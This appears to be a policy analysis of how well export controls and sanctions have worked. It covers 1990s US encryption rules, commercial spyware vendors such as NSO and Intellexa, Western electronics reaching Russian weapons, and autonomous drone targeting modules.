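American officials had looked instead for general-purpose software with encryption built in. A study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, found none from any manufacturer outside the United States. Foreigners could therefore choose from hundreds of programs made only for security, but could get almost no browsers or word processors with strong encryption built in. Whether encryption passed the test of foreign availability depended on which kind of software a person thought the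 ban was about.

### Selling against the American rules

Foreign companies used the controls as a selling point. Hoffman and colleagues quote an Estonian company that promised long keys and "no backdoors", and a British one that called exportable American tools "crippled". A Finnish company told customers that its products fell outside American export rules and so could be used in any country where encryption was legal.

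A German firm and an Irish-British one each sold software that worked alongside a 40-bit American browser and protected the connection with a 128-bit key. The German firm started in 1994 and broke into internet banking because it could offer German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market, according to a committee advising the US government. American rules meant to keep strong encryption from foreign customers had helped create a foreign supplier, much as buyers of armed drones later turned to China after the United States refused to sell to them.

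Nobody knows how much business American companies lost. The National Research Council's committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, and settled on a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year.

### One published copy

The most famous leak was of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program written by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Somebody else posted it to an online discussion group, and it soon spread around the world. When someone publishes a program on purpose, as developers now do with open-weight AI models, the formula for the chance of a first leak hardly matters, because the first leak is certain and nobody can take it back.

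The government tried to enforce the rules anyway. Customs officers opened an investigation in 1993. While it was open, MIT Press printed PGP's code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily, and the government did not object. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or giving a reason, and Diffie and Landau suspect that the book influenced the decision. The State Department also let the programmer Phil Karn export a textbook containing encryption code but refused to let him export a disk with the same code.

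Cryptographers ridiculed the rule that let code be exported in print but not in electronic form, asking whether the government thought terrorists couldn't type. The National Research Council's committee saw some logic in the rule, because typing in the code added a step and a chance of error, and the policy relied on many such obstacles. The committee thought that two good copies of PGP abroad were no threat to national security, but that 20 million might be.

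PGP never came close to everyday use in the 1990s. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed about a dozen people involved in the decade's policy fights, and several remembered PGP as far too hard for ordinary people to use. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer from 1992 to 1994, thought the agency would have let everyone else write encryption software if no company earning more than ten million dollars a year did so. It expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. These are memories from 25 years later, and some interviewees had reputations to protect, but their accounts fit what the National Research Council's committee wrote at the time.

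PGP users were also easier to single out when few people had the software. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. If hardly anyone encrypts, an encrypted message stands out and the equipment records it, but if nearly everyone does, even with weak keys, the eavesdropper has too much material to handle. Widespread use of even 40-bit keys would therefore have been a nuisance to the agencies.

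### What came built in

Most people use whatever security comes with their software. Netscape made a boxed version of its browser for North America, with keys that could be 128 bits or longer. The version it put on the internet had 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it. Americans were free to use the strong version, but most took the weak one because downloading it was much easier. Microsoft shipped a version of its Windows NT operating system worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, but the National Research Council's committee expected that many never would.

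No law limited the encryption that Americans could buy in the United States, but software companies sold the same weak version to everyone because a second version was expensive. The extra programming cost relatively little, but the company also had to market, support and maintain both versions and make sure they worked together. Selling a separate strong version also made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. About half the sales of American information technology companies were abroad, so most of them had good reason to design their products to meet the export rules.

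Some companies left encryption out of their products. One told the committee it had removed every cryptographic feature from a product, even those that only checked a user's identity, which the rules exempted. Others gave up after informal talks with officials and never applied for a licence, so counts of refused licences understated the controls' effect. The FBI told the committee that the controls "may well have slowed" sales of encryption products inside the United States.

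### How long was the delay?

Critics who said that the controls had failed judged them by how many people could get strong encryption. They were right on that measure by 1996, when the committee thought that probably hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download it. The major powers made their own ciphers, so they did not need American products. The ban did very little to stop buyers who knew what they wanted.

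Supporters of the controls judged them by how much traffic people encrypted, and how soon. Much of what the agencies intercepted was still unencrypted. The committee agreed that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption around the world, because American companies made over half of all information technology sales and foreign companies had not filled the gap. But it added that Americans hardly used encryption either, so some of the delay probably came from lack of interest. The comparison with Americans is imperfect because the controls had weakened their software too.

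The best-documented delay is in browser encryption. Netscape had a 128-bit version of its browser for Americans by February 1996, but ordinary foreign customers could not lawfully get an equally secure one from an American company until January 2000. That is a delay of about four years, although banks and determined users could get around it with foreign software.

It is much less certain how much the controls delayed actual use. If they had been the main obstacle, use should have jumped when they ended. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, very few people used encryption even then, because it cost extra, was hard to set up and slowed computers down. Diffie and Landau also described the encrypted share of the world's communications as "minuscule" after the rules changed. The controls could still be partly responsible, since organisations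 are slow to replace software they depend on, and the committee found that the controls had also delayed common standards for encryption. But a good part of the delay would probably have happened anyway.

Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, conclude that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Their opposition gives the conclusion some weight, but for most of those forty years few civilians wanted encryption, so there was little demand to hold back. The real test came in the 1990s, when the controls seem to have kept everyday software weaker for a few years, at a growing cost to American companies.

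### What was left in 2000

Several pressures ended the policy. Online shopping needed encryption, and programmers around the world were adding it to open-source software that no single company controlled. A US federal court had ruled that encryption code was speech, so the controls might be unconstitutional. A bill to loosen them had passed all five House committees that reviewed it. Jarvis and Martin argue that industry's warnings about lost foreign markets did the most to end key recovery.

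Because buyers could get encryption abroad, Washington had also tried to extend the ban to other sellers. In December 1998 it persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group behind the shoulder-fired missile guidelines, to cover mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But each member could still decide its own exports, and in June 2000 the EU announced the end of such controls among its members and their close partners.

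The January 2000 rules still banned exports to seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism. Companies could sell retail products to almost anyone, but they needed a licence for most sales to foreign governments of equipment that protected large communications networks. That October the United States dropped the distinction between government and private buyers for 23 friendly countries. The remaining controls applied to products with few buyers. Most of those buyers were known by name and depended on the seller for support, so a licensing office could monitor these sales far more easily than downloads.

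## Commercial spyware

Commercial spyware gives its user remote access to someone else's phone or computer without permission, so that the user can copy messages or switch on the microphone. Like the encryption products that the United States continued to control after 2000, it has few buyers, and they depend on the seller for support. The main buyers are governments. At least 80 countries have bought spyware from commercial vendors, according to *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The best-known products are Pegasus, made by Israel's NSO Group, and Predator, sold by a cluster of companies called Intellexa.

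### Software that goes stale

Spyware gets into a phone through exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of flaws in the phone's software. Phones have several layers of protection, so a vendor usually needs a chain of exploits. When Apple or Google fixes one of the flaws, the chain stops working on every phone that installs the update, and the vendor has to find or buy a replacement. AI models that can hunt for flaws may make this easier. Replacements are expensive. *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* (Vögele, 2025) cites reports that a Russian broker and an Emirati start-up each offered up to 20 million dollars for the most powerful smartphone exploits.

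Customers also need servers to deliver the spyware and collect the data, as well as training and technical help. A leaked 2021 Intellexa proposal discussed round-the-clock remote support. Vendors' role in the spying itself is disputed. NSO says that only its clients operate Pegasus and that its staff cannot see what the system collects. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, quotes Amnesty International's reply that NSO's internal documents show the company running the delivery servers and monitoring customers' systems. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can run a server without reading what passes through it. But if Amnesty is right about the servers, a customer that loses NSO's help will soon be unable to use Pegasus.

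A sales ban on spyware can still have an effect after the first leak if it interrupts the supply of new exploits, because a stolen copy of Pegasus would lose its usefulness as phones received updates. Liberia's fighters similarly depended on regular ammunition shipments. By contrast, a copy of PGP that reached Europe in the 1990s kept working regardless of what the American government did next.

Old spyware can keep working for a while, however, because many people are slow to update their phones. Vögele reports that one vendor's customer apparently kept using products that the vendor had meant to retire, and that a hacking group backed by Russia may have used the same exploits as Intellexa and NSO. But each further use makes discovery more likely. Industry insiders told Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026), for *Mythical Beasts*, a later Atlantic Council report on middlemen, that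 as resold tools keep circulating, defenders detect them more often and they work less well.

### What the restrictions cover

Governments have mostly restricted spyware piecemeal. The table lists the main measures up to 2024, which Roberts, Herr and colleagues describe.

| Date | Measure | What it restricts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | The Wassenaar Arrangement adds "intrusion software" to its list of dual-use goods | Exports from member states, which need a licence |
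| November 2021 | The US Commerce Department adds NSO and Candiru, another Israeli vendor, to its Entity List | American exports to those companies |
| March 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on spyware | US agencies' use of spyware that threatens national security |
| July 2023 | The Commerce Department lists four Intellexa companies | American exports to those companies |
| February 2024 | Britain and France launch the Pall Mall Process | Nothing directly, since governments and companies are discussing principles |
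| March 2024 | The US Treasury sanctions Intellexa's founder, one other person and five companies | Americans' dealings with them |

Only the Wassenaar entries cover the vendor's own exports, and they require a licence rather than ban the sale. The members revised the wording after security researchers complained about it. How strict the control is depends on the government issuing the licence. A European Parliament inquiry found that Greece had facilitated an export of Predator that ended up with Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group that also acquired advanced shoulder-fired missiles. Italy was stricter in 2016, when it revoked a leading vendor's export licence, but the company survived and changed its owner and name three years later.

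After the United States added NSO and Candiru to its export blacklist in 2021, exporters who wanted to sell to either company faced a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). Such listings make it harder for a spyware vendor to get American technology, but they do not stop foreign governments from buying its spyware.

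A private lawsuit went further against NSO by restricting whom it could target. WhatsApp sued the company for hacking its users, and a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge cut the damages to $4 million but also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). If NSO complies, the order probably costs it more than the original damages would have, because it can no longer use one of the most popular apps to break into phones.

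The same month, NSO confirmed that American investors had bought it. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three executives linked to Intellexa. Vögele sees a pattern of some sanctioned vendors using acquisitions to regain legitimacy and access to Western markets. A restriction is much weaker if the companies it covers expect to outlast it, because investors and staff then have a reason to stay.

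In February 2026, by contrast, Greek courts convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, including its founder, Tal Dilian, of illegal access to computer systems and related crimes. Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, reports that they face up to eight years in prison. Renaming a company is less useful for escaping a prison sentence than for escaping a trade listing.

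### Is the market growing?

The Atlantic Council's dataset is the best public evidence on the size of the industry. Roberts, Herr and colleagues began with vendors that journalists and human rights researchers had already exposed. They searched company registers for connected businesses and people, and required at least two public sources for each entry. The first edition covered 1992 to 2023 and had 435 entries in 42 countries. Only 49 were vendors, while 179 were individuals and 95 were investors.

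Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025) list 561 entries in 46 countries in the second edition of *Mythical Beasts* and conclude that the market is growing. It may well be, but the total is poor evidence for that, because it also rises when researchers find entries they had missed. Of the 130 entries they added, 43 were new in 2024. The rest were older, including a group of ten resellers in Mexico that had been operating since at least 2011. Only four of the additions were vendors.

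Declines also appear late in the dataset, because the researchers recorded a company as active if it showed no sign of activity in 2024 but had not formally closed. A vendor that sanctions had driven out of business could therefore stay in the count until it formally closed.

The number of American investors in the sample rose from 11 to 31, and all twenty newcomers entered the market in 2024, while Washington was tightening its restrictions. That made the United States the largest source of investors in the sample. Some American investment went to companies the restrictions were meant to hurt. In early 2025 an American firm invested in Candiru, which had been on the Entity List for more than three years. Graham and colleagues call this an enforcement gap, because a listing limits what Americans may export to a company but doesn't stop them from investing in it.

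Twenty investors entered the business in a single year, which suggests they did not expect the restrictions to ruin it. The count does not show how much they invested, but like the share prices of arms makers in embargoed wars, it gives some idea of what well-informed people expected.

### Predator after the sanctions

Predator provides something close to a natural experiment, because researchers were already watching its servers when the United States imposed sanctions in March 2024. Each customer seems to have its own set of servers, and analysts at the security company Recorded Future can often trace a set to a country. Around that time, Recorded Future's *Predator Spyware Operators Rebuild Multi-Tier Infrastructure to Target Mobile Devices* listed eleven countries with suspected customers.

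Activity then fell sharply. By 5 September it had resumed, according to Recorded Future's *Predator Spyware Infrastructure Returns Following Exposure and Sanctions* (2024), on new servers with an extra layer that made the customers harder to identify. The interruption therefore lasted six months at most. It was probably shorter for some customers, since two web addresses that Vögele links to a customer in Iraq first appeared in early July 2024, the month the news site CyberScoop reported the decline.

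Predator also kept gaining customers. Recorded Future's *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified* (2025) reports that a suspected operation in Mozambique began in the first half of 2024. But it found fewer operators than before, and CyberScoop's *Predator spyware activity surfaces in new places with new tricks* reported in June 2025 that activity was still below its earlier level.

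The eleven countries named in March 2024 give a rough estimate of the longer-term fall. In late 2025, according to Vögele, customers in four of them (Angola, Kazakhstan, Mongolia and Saudi Arabia) were still in contact with servers that seem to play a central role in the Predator network. Customers in Botswana, Egypt and Trinidad and Tobago had gone quiet between March and June 2025. Between about a quarter and two-thirds of the original customers may therefore have stopped, depending on what happened in the other four countries. Mozambique, whose operation remained active until at least June 2025, offset some of that loss.

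The sanctions were probably not the only reason some customers stopped. The three customers that went quiet did so a year or more after the first sanctions, although the United States had added more in September 2024. Publicity seems to have worked faster in some places. The suspected customer in the Democratic Republic of Congo stopped about two weeks after Recorded Future reported on it. The one in Angola stopped at around the same time but started again in early 2025, so its government may only have been waiting for the attention to pass.

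The fall may also be smaller than it looks. SecurityWeek noted that the decline reported in July 2024 could mean Intellexa had become better at avoiding detection. Vögele saw fewer Predator servers in 2025 than in 2024 and thinks activity slowed, but also found that the vendor had made its servers harder to detect and to link to particular countries. Researchers can count only the servers they find, and their published reports show the vendor what it needs to hide.

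The measures probably led to a modest fall in the number of customers, and may also have made the service worse. Vögele argues that sanctions and secrecy make it harder for a vendor to get technology and support, and may push its staff towards personal devices and informal suppliers, which are easier to hack. A government that buys from such a vendor risks exposing its own operations.

### New names and new addresses

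Vendors can make a listing less effective by changing their names or moving to another country. Candiru changed its name four times in nine years, but it did so before the United States listed it in 2021, and the listing covered its other known names. Renaming may confuse journalists and investors more than it hinders a government that keeps its list up to date. In the Atlantic Council's first dataset, one vendor in seven had changed its name, compared with about a third of the holding companies that owned vendors and other firms.

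Moving a business is probably more useful, because export rules depend on where a company sells from. One Israeli vendor set up a company in Cyprus in 2017. The vendor later told a court that the company's only purpose was to promote its products in the EU, while Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold describe it as a way around export rules. After researchers exposed its spyware in 2023, the vendor said it was closing down, though it remained on Israel's company register. The publicity seems to have worked, but the vendor's founders could start again. Two of them had come from NSO, and founders in the dataset had been involved in 2.2 companies on average.

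Intellexa has companies in many countries, and the American sanctions of March 2024 left out five that researchers had already identified. Vögele used trade records to trace deliveries from a company linked to a group of Czech firms connected to Intellexa. At least one delivery went straight to the final customer, and others went through importers in Kazakhstan and the Philippines. Unlike downloads of PGP, these shipments leave customs records that could help governments enforce a ban on spyware.

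### Resellers

Many vendors sell through resellers, who repackage the spyware and often add training or local support. Brokers mostly trade in single exploits. Both can supply buyers that the vendor could not lawfully or openly supply itself. Bangladesh, for example, bans direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it acquired Israeli-made surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In Mexico, resellers sold Pegasus to government bodies under contracts that concealed both the product and its maker.

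Brokers also make the trade more expensive. People in the industry told Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15% to the price of an exploit, so three brokers would raise it by 33 to 52%. That would cut purchases by a quarter to a third at an elasticity of 1, and by 13 to 19% at an elasticity of 0.5. These markups are anecdotal, and an exploit is only part of what a government pays for.

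Permitted customers also pay resellers' markups. One reseller added nearly 1.5 million dollars to the price of Pegasus when it sold the system to Poland's anti-corruption agency, a permitted buyer. A markup is therefore not necessarily a premium caused by a ban, and it does little to single out the customers a government wants to stop.

Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold want brokers and resellers to disclose their suppliers, owners and investors to governments. They also propose a voluntary certificate that would speed up licensing for low-risk deals. These ideas resemble the registration and licensing of arms brokers, and would have the same weakness when the customer's government misuses the product.

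### Governments that want to keep buying

Many of the governments that write the rules on spyware also use it. Fourteen of the EU's 27 member states have bought from NSO alone. In 2023 the European Parliament called for stronger safeguards, but by November 2026 its recommendations remained unimplemented, according to Rijtano. In October the EU had no law aimed specifically at the misuse of spyware, although spyware users had targeted at least 18 EU officials and 10 members of the European Parliament. Panagiotopoulos (2026) notes in *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* that one of those members was serving on the Parliament's spyware inquiry when someone hacked his phone with Pegasus.

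Poland has gone further than most countries in investigating its own officials. In December 2026 prosecutors said they had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus under the previous government. Prime Minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO had full access to the information Pegasus collected. NSO has long denied having such access.

Roberts, Herr and colleagues oppose a complete ban on spyware. They expect that governments without it would press harder for built-in access to encrypted services, which would weaken security for everyone. Their prediction has a precedent in the American push for key recovery in the 1990s.

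## Sanctioned electronics in Russian weapons

A chip maker sells through distributors to thousands of buyers and has no control over a chip once it is sold, whereas a spyware vendor has few customers and can stop supporting any of them. Since February 2022 a large coalition of governments has tried to keep chips and similar parts out of Russian missiles and drones, yet Ukrainian investigators still regularly find them in the wreckage. These finds prove that some parts get past the controls, but they can't show how many. Economists have tried to estimate that from customs records, which give values, prices and routes for the same goods.

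### What the controls cover

The United States began restricting exports to Russia on 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion, and many other governments brought in similar rules. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) counts 45 jurisdictions with their own sanctions, not including China, India or Turkey. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a brief from the French research institute CEPII, reports that the rules cover 2,067 of 4,646 types of product, from night-vision equipment to perfume.

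Some of these goods matter much more to Russian weapons than others, so the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan drew up a shared priority list. It had 38 entries in July 2023 and 50 by February 2024, when the US export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published its *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024). Each entry is a six-digit code from the Harmonized System, the worldwide customs classification. Integrated circuits are at the top because guided weapons need them, Russia does not make them and few other countries do. Lower entries cover radio parts, bearings, optics and computer-controlled machine tools.

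The allies have kept extending the rules. In June 2024 BIS added 522 codes for industrial goods to the list of products that need a licence. In July 2026 EU ambassadors agreed on a 21st sanctions package, aimed largely at banks, crypto firms and the oil trade, according to Xinhua's *EU agrees on 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026).

### Counting trade from the other side

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so many researchers use mirror statistics, which add up what other countries report selling to Russia. The Kyiv School of Economics' *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) does this every quarter for goods on the priority list. It has no figures from the United Arab Emirates and only partial ones from Hong Kong and Kazakhstan, but Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that it covers 97 to 98% of Russia's imports. The missing 2 to 3% could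 matter a good deal, since the Emirates and Hong Kong are among the places suspected of passing on controlled goods.

Customs codes are also too broad to identify a particular product. A Chinese chip and an American chip resold by a Chinese trader can have the same six-digit code. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, points out that trade statistics therefore can't fully separate re-exports from a country's own products. Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, says some traders declare false codes, which officials find hard to check. Quantities are less reliable than values because many countries report only weight, a poor way to count machines.

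Other researchers use Russia's own customs records, which list individual shipments with their seller, brand and price. These records may include shipments that the exporting country never reported, but they largely miss goods that arrive through Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia. They seem to show much higher semiconductor imports than mirror statistics do, as Simola (2023) noted in *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products*. Mirror statistics therefore probably exaggerate the fall in chip imports.

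### How far imports fell

Ito compared the EU's direct exports of controlled goods to Russia with its other exports, before and after the invasion, and estimated that the embargoes cut the controlled exports by 73%. For goods on the priority list, the estimated fall was 93%. Russia then turned to other suppliers, and researchers disagree about how much of the lost trade those suppliers replaced.

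In June 2023 the Kyiv School reported that Russia's imports of critical components had come close to their pre-war value by the end of 2022. Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, found that imports of priority goods in the first half of 2023 were about 40% below their value in the first half of 2021. Both findings can be right, because fewer than half of the Kyiv School's critical components were under EU sanctions, and the Kyiv School used Russian customs records while Simola used trading partners' records (mirror statistics). For the 50 priority goods alone, Risinger and Hilgenstock now find that the value of imports fell by more than half for an extended period and has not recovered to its pre-war level.

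Emlinger and Lefebvre seem to contradict this. They calculate that by 2023 suppliers outside the coalition had fully replaced lost Western sales in 73% of priority products. But this figure is a share of product types, so a minor type of bearing counts as much as processors. They also relied partly on Russian declarations, which may include chips that exporters never reported.

Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade sanctions*, also used Russian customs data and found a lasting fall of 27% in total imports of sanctioned products through 2023, even after allowing for rerouting and replacement suppliers. They compared sanctioned with unsanctioned goods, so a general slump in Russian trade should not explain the result. Imports of sanctioned products probably fell by between a quarter and a half, with priority goods towards the upper end.

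The shift in suppliers from the EU to China is much clearer. According to Emlinger and Lefebvre, the EU's share of Russia's imports of restricted products fell from 76% in 2021 to 17% in 2023, while China's rose from 25% to 63%. The two 2021 figures can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100% even before counting American or Korean goods. China's figure is more believable, because Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that it supplied 25 to 30% of Russia's priority goods before the war. They estimate that it now supplies around 75 to 85%.

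### Paying more for less

Most of these totals are in dollars, and an import bill can recover while the amount of goods does not. Ball bearings, which are on the priority list, are a good example. Between 2021 and 2024 the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, according to Ma (2025), in *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*. Suppose that Russia bought 100 kilograms in 2021 at 10 dollars each, for 1,000 dollars. In 2024 it would have paid 1,760 dollars for 87 kilograms, or about 20.20 dollars each. The price per unit roughly doubled:

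1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.02

Russia was getting fewer bearings from China, even though the dollar figures alone would have implied a large increase. It was not necessarily getting fewer overall. Simola found that nearly half of the ball bearings Russia imported in the first half of 2023 came from Malaysia.

The ball-bearing figures come from *From sanctions to price surges*, a BOFIT study by Korhonen and Simola (2025). It compares what Russia and other countries paid for the same types of goods, to separate the effect of the controls from worldwide inflation. The table shows the study's main result, as The Moscow Times reported it in *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*, beside Simola's earlier figures. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

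| Seller and period | Price rise for Russia | Price rise for other buyers | Extra rise for Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turkey, first half of 2021 to first half of 2023 | 80% | 19% | 51% |
| China, first half of 2021 to first half of 2023 | 78% | 12% | 59% |
| China, 2021 to 2024 | 87% | 9% | 72% |

The Kyiv School's tracker gives a much larger premium, with Russia paying China about 300% more for priority goods in 2025 than China's other customers did. But Russia's premium over the world price, across all its suppliers, was below 50% for most of the war and seems to have shrunk recently. Risinger and Hilgenstock explain that the figures differ because China sells many of these goods cheaply, so a price 300% above its usual one may not be far above what the rest of the world pays. They warn that the results depend heavily on method, and make no claim that the controls caused the premium.

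A premium of 300% almost certainly overstates how much the controls raised prices. Russia already paid China more than other customers did before the invasion. A customs price is also value divided by quantity, and one code can cover very different goods. If a Russian factory that used to buy German machine tools now buys the best Chinese ones, the average price of its Chinese purchases goes up even if no Chinese seller has raised a price. The same problem affects the BOFIT figures, though probably less, because they measure changes from 2021. The extra rise of 50 to 70% in the table is a more reasonable guide.

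Emlinger and Lefebvre found that Russia paid 122% more for priority goods from countries outside the coalition than it otherwise would have. Exporters' own prices rose by about 45%, and the gap between the price on leaving the exporting country and the price on reaching Russia widened by about 54%, which together account for the increase (1.45 × 1.54 ≈ 2.2). They attribute the wider gap to transport and insurance, but the increase is large for goods as light as microchips, so some of it is probably a middleman's markup added in transit.

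Russia also seems to be getting worse goods. Before the invasion, imports from coalition countries cost on average 78% more than the same types of product from elsewhere, which suggests they were of higher quality. Price rises since then have roughly cancelled that difference, so Russian buyers now pay roughly Western prices for substitutes that used to be cheaper. In surveys that Simola cites, Russian companies often say the substitutes, particularly Chinese ones, are lower in quality.

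### Western goods by other routes

A Chinese company that sells its own bearings to Russia breaks no Chinese rule. Rerouting, by contrast, involves goods that the coalition meant to stop. To measure it, Chupilkin and colleagues sorted the goods in Russian import records from 2016 to 2023 by brand. They counted a Western-branded machine as intermediated trade if it came from a trader in a country outside the coalition.

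Direct imports of Western brands fell by about 70%. For controlled industrial and dual-use goods, trade through intermediaries replaced around a fifth of the loss by value, but probably nearer a sixth by quantity, because those goods had become roughly 25% more expensive relative to other brands. Russian buyers replaced another 23% of the lost dual-use trade and 39% of the lost industrial trade by switching to brands from countries outside the coalition. More than half of the lost dual-use trade was not replaced, at least across the borders these records cover.

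The new routes seem to have taken a little over a year to develop, since the share of Western goods coming through intermediaries began to rise in the second month after the sanctions and levelled off only in mid-2023. Russia may have used stocks to cover part of the delay, as Emlinger and Lefebvre found that its imports of restricted goods spiked just before the invasion. Almost a quarter of Western-branded imports under sanctions, by value, used a combination of product, brand and exporting country that had not appeared in earlier records, so a watchlist based on past trade would have missed them.

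Some Western companies also imposed their own sales bans by leaving Russia. Imports of their brands fell the most, but intermediaries' share of the remaining imports rose by 44 percentage points, compared with 21 for companies that were putting off a decision. So a company's refusal to sell reduced supply, although traders replaced part of what was lost.

Ito used a different test for rerouting, checking for each product whether countries that imported more from the EU after the invasion also exported more to Russia. In China, India, Turkey, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, there was usually a link, but it was tiny. Doubling a country's imports of a controlled good from the EU was associated with about 2% more exports of it to Russia, and about 7% more for priority goods passing through India. Ito concludes that replacement by other suppliers undermined the EU's embargoes more than rerouting did.

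Chupilkin and colleagues probably found more rerouting because their method catches goods that never enter the EU. A Western company may make its product in a Chinese factory, and a Hong Kong trader can then send it directly to Russia. Ito's test would count that as ordinary Chinese or Hong Kong trade. Ito also did not test Hong Kong as a transit country, although it took over much of the supply of some kinds of chip from coalition countries. Risinger and Hilgenstock think this could mean that most of those chips are still coalition-made.

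*Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2025), by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, identified 55 Hong Kong companies that supplied Russia with at least $55 million worth of priority goods between January 2024 and February 2025. More than half the goods, by value, were of Taiwanese origin. About 38% of the companies were founded after the invasion. That share is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all Hong Kong trading companies are that new, but some also had almost no capital and shared an address with other suppliers.

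Governments seem slow to sanction new companies. Nearly a third of the 55 companies were under sanctions, but only one in ten of those founded in 2023 and none of those founded in 2024 were. Like the founders of spyware vendors, the owner of a sanctioned company can start another.

Banks may be easier to pressure, because a bank cannot easily replace its access to dollars. In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Hong Kong's largest banks were refusing Russian payments in 2024, according to StateWatch. EconPol's *Russia Monitor* (2024) reported that payment problems had held down Russian imports despite strong demand. The threat did not immediately raise the premium that Russia paid China, so it may have worked by stopping some deals.

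### A failed ban or a tax?

Russia still builds weapons, so the controls have failed if their aim was to stop production. The Moscow Times quoted a source close to the Russian government who told Reuters that without Chinese technology "we would not have been able to make a single missile". Simola thinks the controls have done real damage, but agrees that the costs have not been high enough to halt the war.

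Emlinger and Lefebvre argue that nobody could reasonably expect trade sanctions by only some countries to cut off supply, except for a few especially sensitive products. They see the controls as a kind of tax that makes Russia's purchases more expensive and lower in quality. Much of the extra money Russia pays goes to exporters in China and Turkey. The higher prices may also do little to limit the number of missiles. If, hypothetically, imported parts made up a tenth of a missile's cost, doubling their price would make the missile only 10% more expensive.

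Treating the controls as a tax explains the prices well, but not the fall in imports. If the controls had only raised prices, Russia's spending on priority goods should have stayed level at a demand elasticity of 1 and risen at 0.5, even without the extra demand from the war. Instead, recorded spending fell by at least 40%. Cheaper substitutes can't explain that drop, because their prices had risen by about enough to cancel the saving. Exporters may have hidden part of the trade, particularly in chips, but some Russian buyers probably could not find a willing seller, or a bank to handle the payment, at any price they would accept.

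The shortage hurt Russian industry. Egorov and colleagues found that output fell by 14% at companies that had relied on imports the sanctions later covered, with similar declines along the military supply chain. Competitors did not make up the lost output. Weapons factories may have had priority for scarce parts, leaving civilian companies to absorb more of the shortage.

Computer-controlled machine tools are the only group of priority goods whose imports have grown since the controls began. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that Russia paid a premium of close to 300% on Chinese machines in 2025, so the higher spending may not have bought more of them. But Russia was willing to pay that premium, and each machine can make parts for years.

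## Autonomous targeting modules and the small computers that run them

Some of the Western electronics that still reach Russia run autonomous targeting software, which lets a weapon find, choose or follow a target without a person steering it. A targeting module is a small computer with this software installed, sometimes with its own camera, that a builder can fit to many kinds of drone. Ukrainian companies make modules for their army. Russian engineers seem to have built an equivalent from a free vision program and a computer costing a few hundred dollars from the American chip company Nvidia.

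### Following a target and choosing one

The Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, can only follow targets that its pilot picks. Volunteers first built it in garages from foam and plywood, before the state paid for mass production. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, describes its guidance. The pilot finds a target through the drone's camera and locks on to it. Onboard software then steers the drone towards it, so the attack continues even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software cannot tell a tank from a tractor, because it only tracks something that moves and stands out from its background.

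The V2U, another Russian drone, carries software that searches the camera's images for the kinds of object it was trained to recognize, such as vehicles or people, and selects one to attack. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in V2Us they recovered in June and July 2025. An operator could have used these to intervene. V2Us recovered that October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could have picked their targets after launch. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone.

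The missing modem is better evidence of autonomy than accounts of how the drones behaved. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled it and then attacked. But the V2Us that Ukraine recovered over the next two months still had modems, so a person may have redirected the group.

The clearest case so far is a strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and killed a 19-year-old student and two other people. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that examiners found no antennas in the wreckage of this drone and others. Each drone carried a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer, and its contents were not encrypted. The examiners found pictures of the terrain,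 which the software had used to navigate, and code listing the kinds of object it would attack, including propane tanks.

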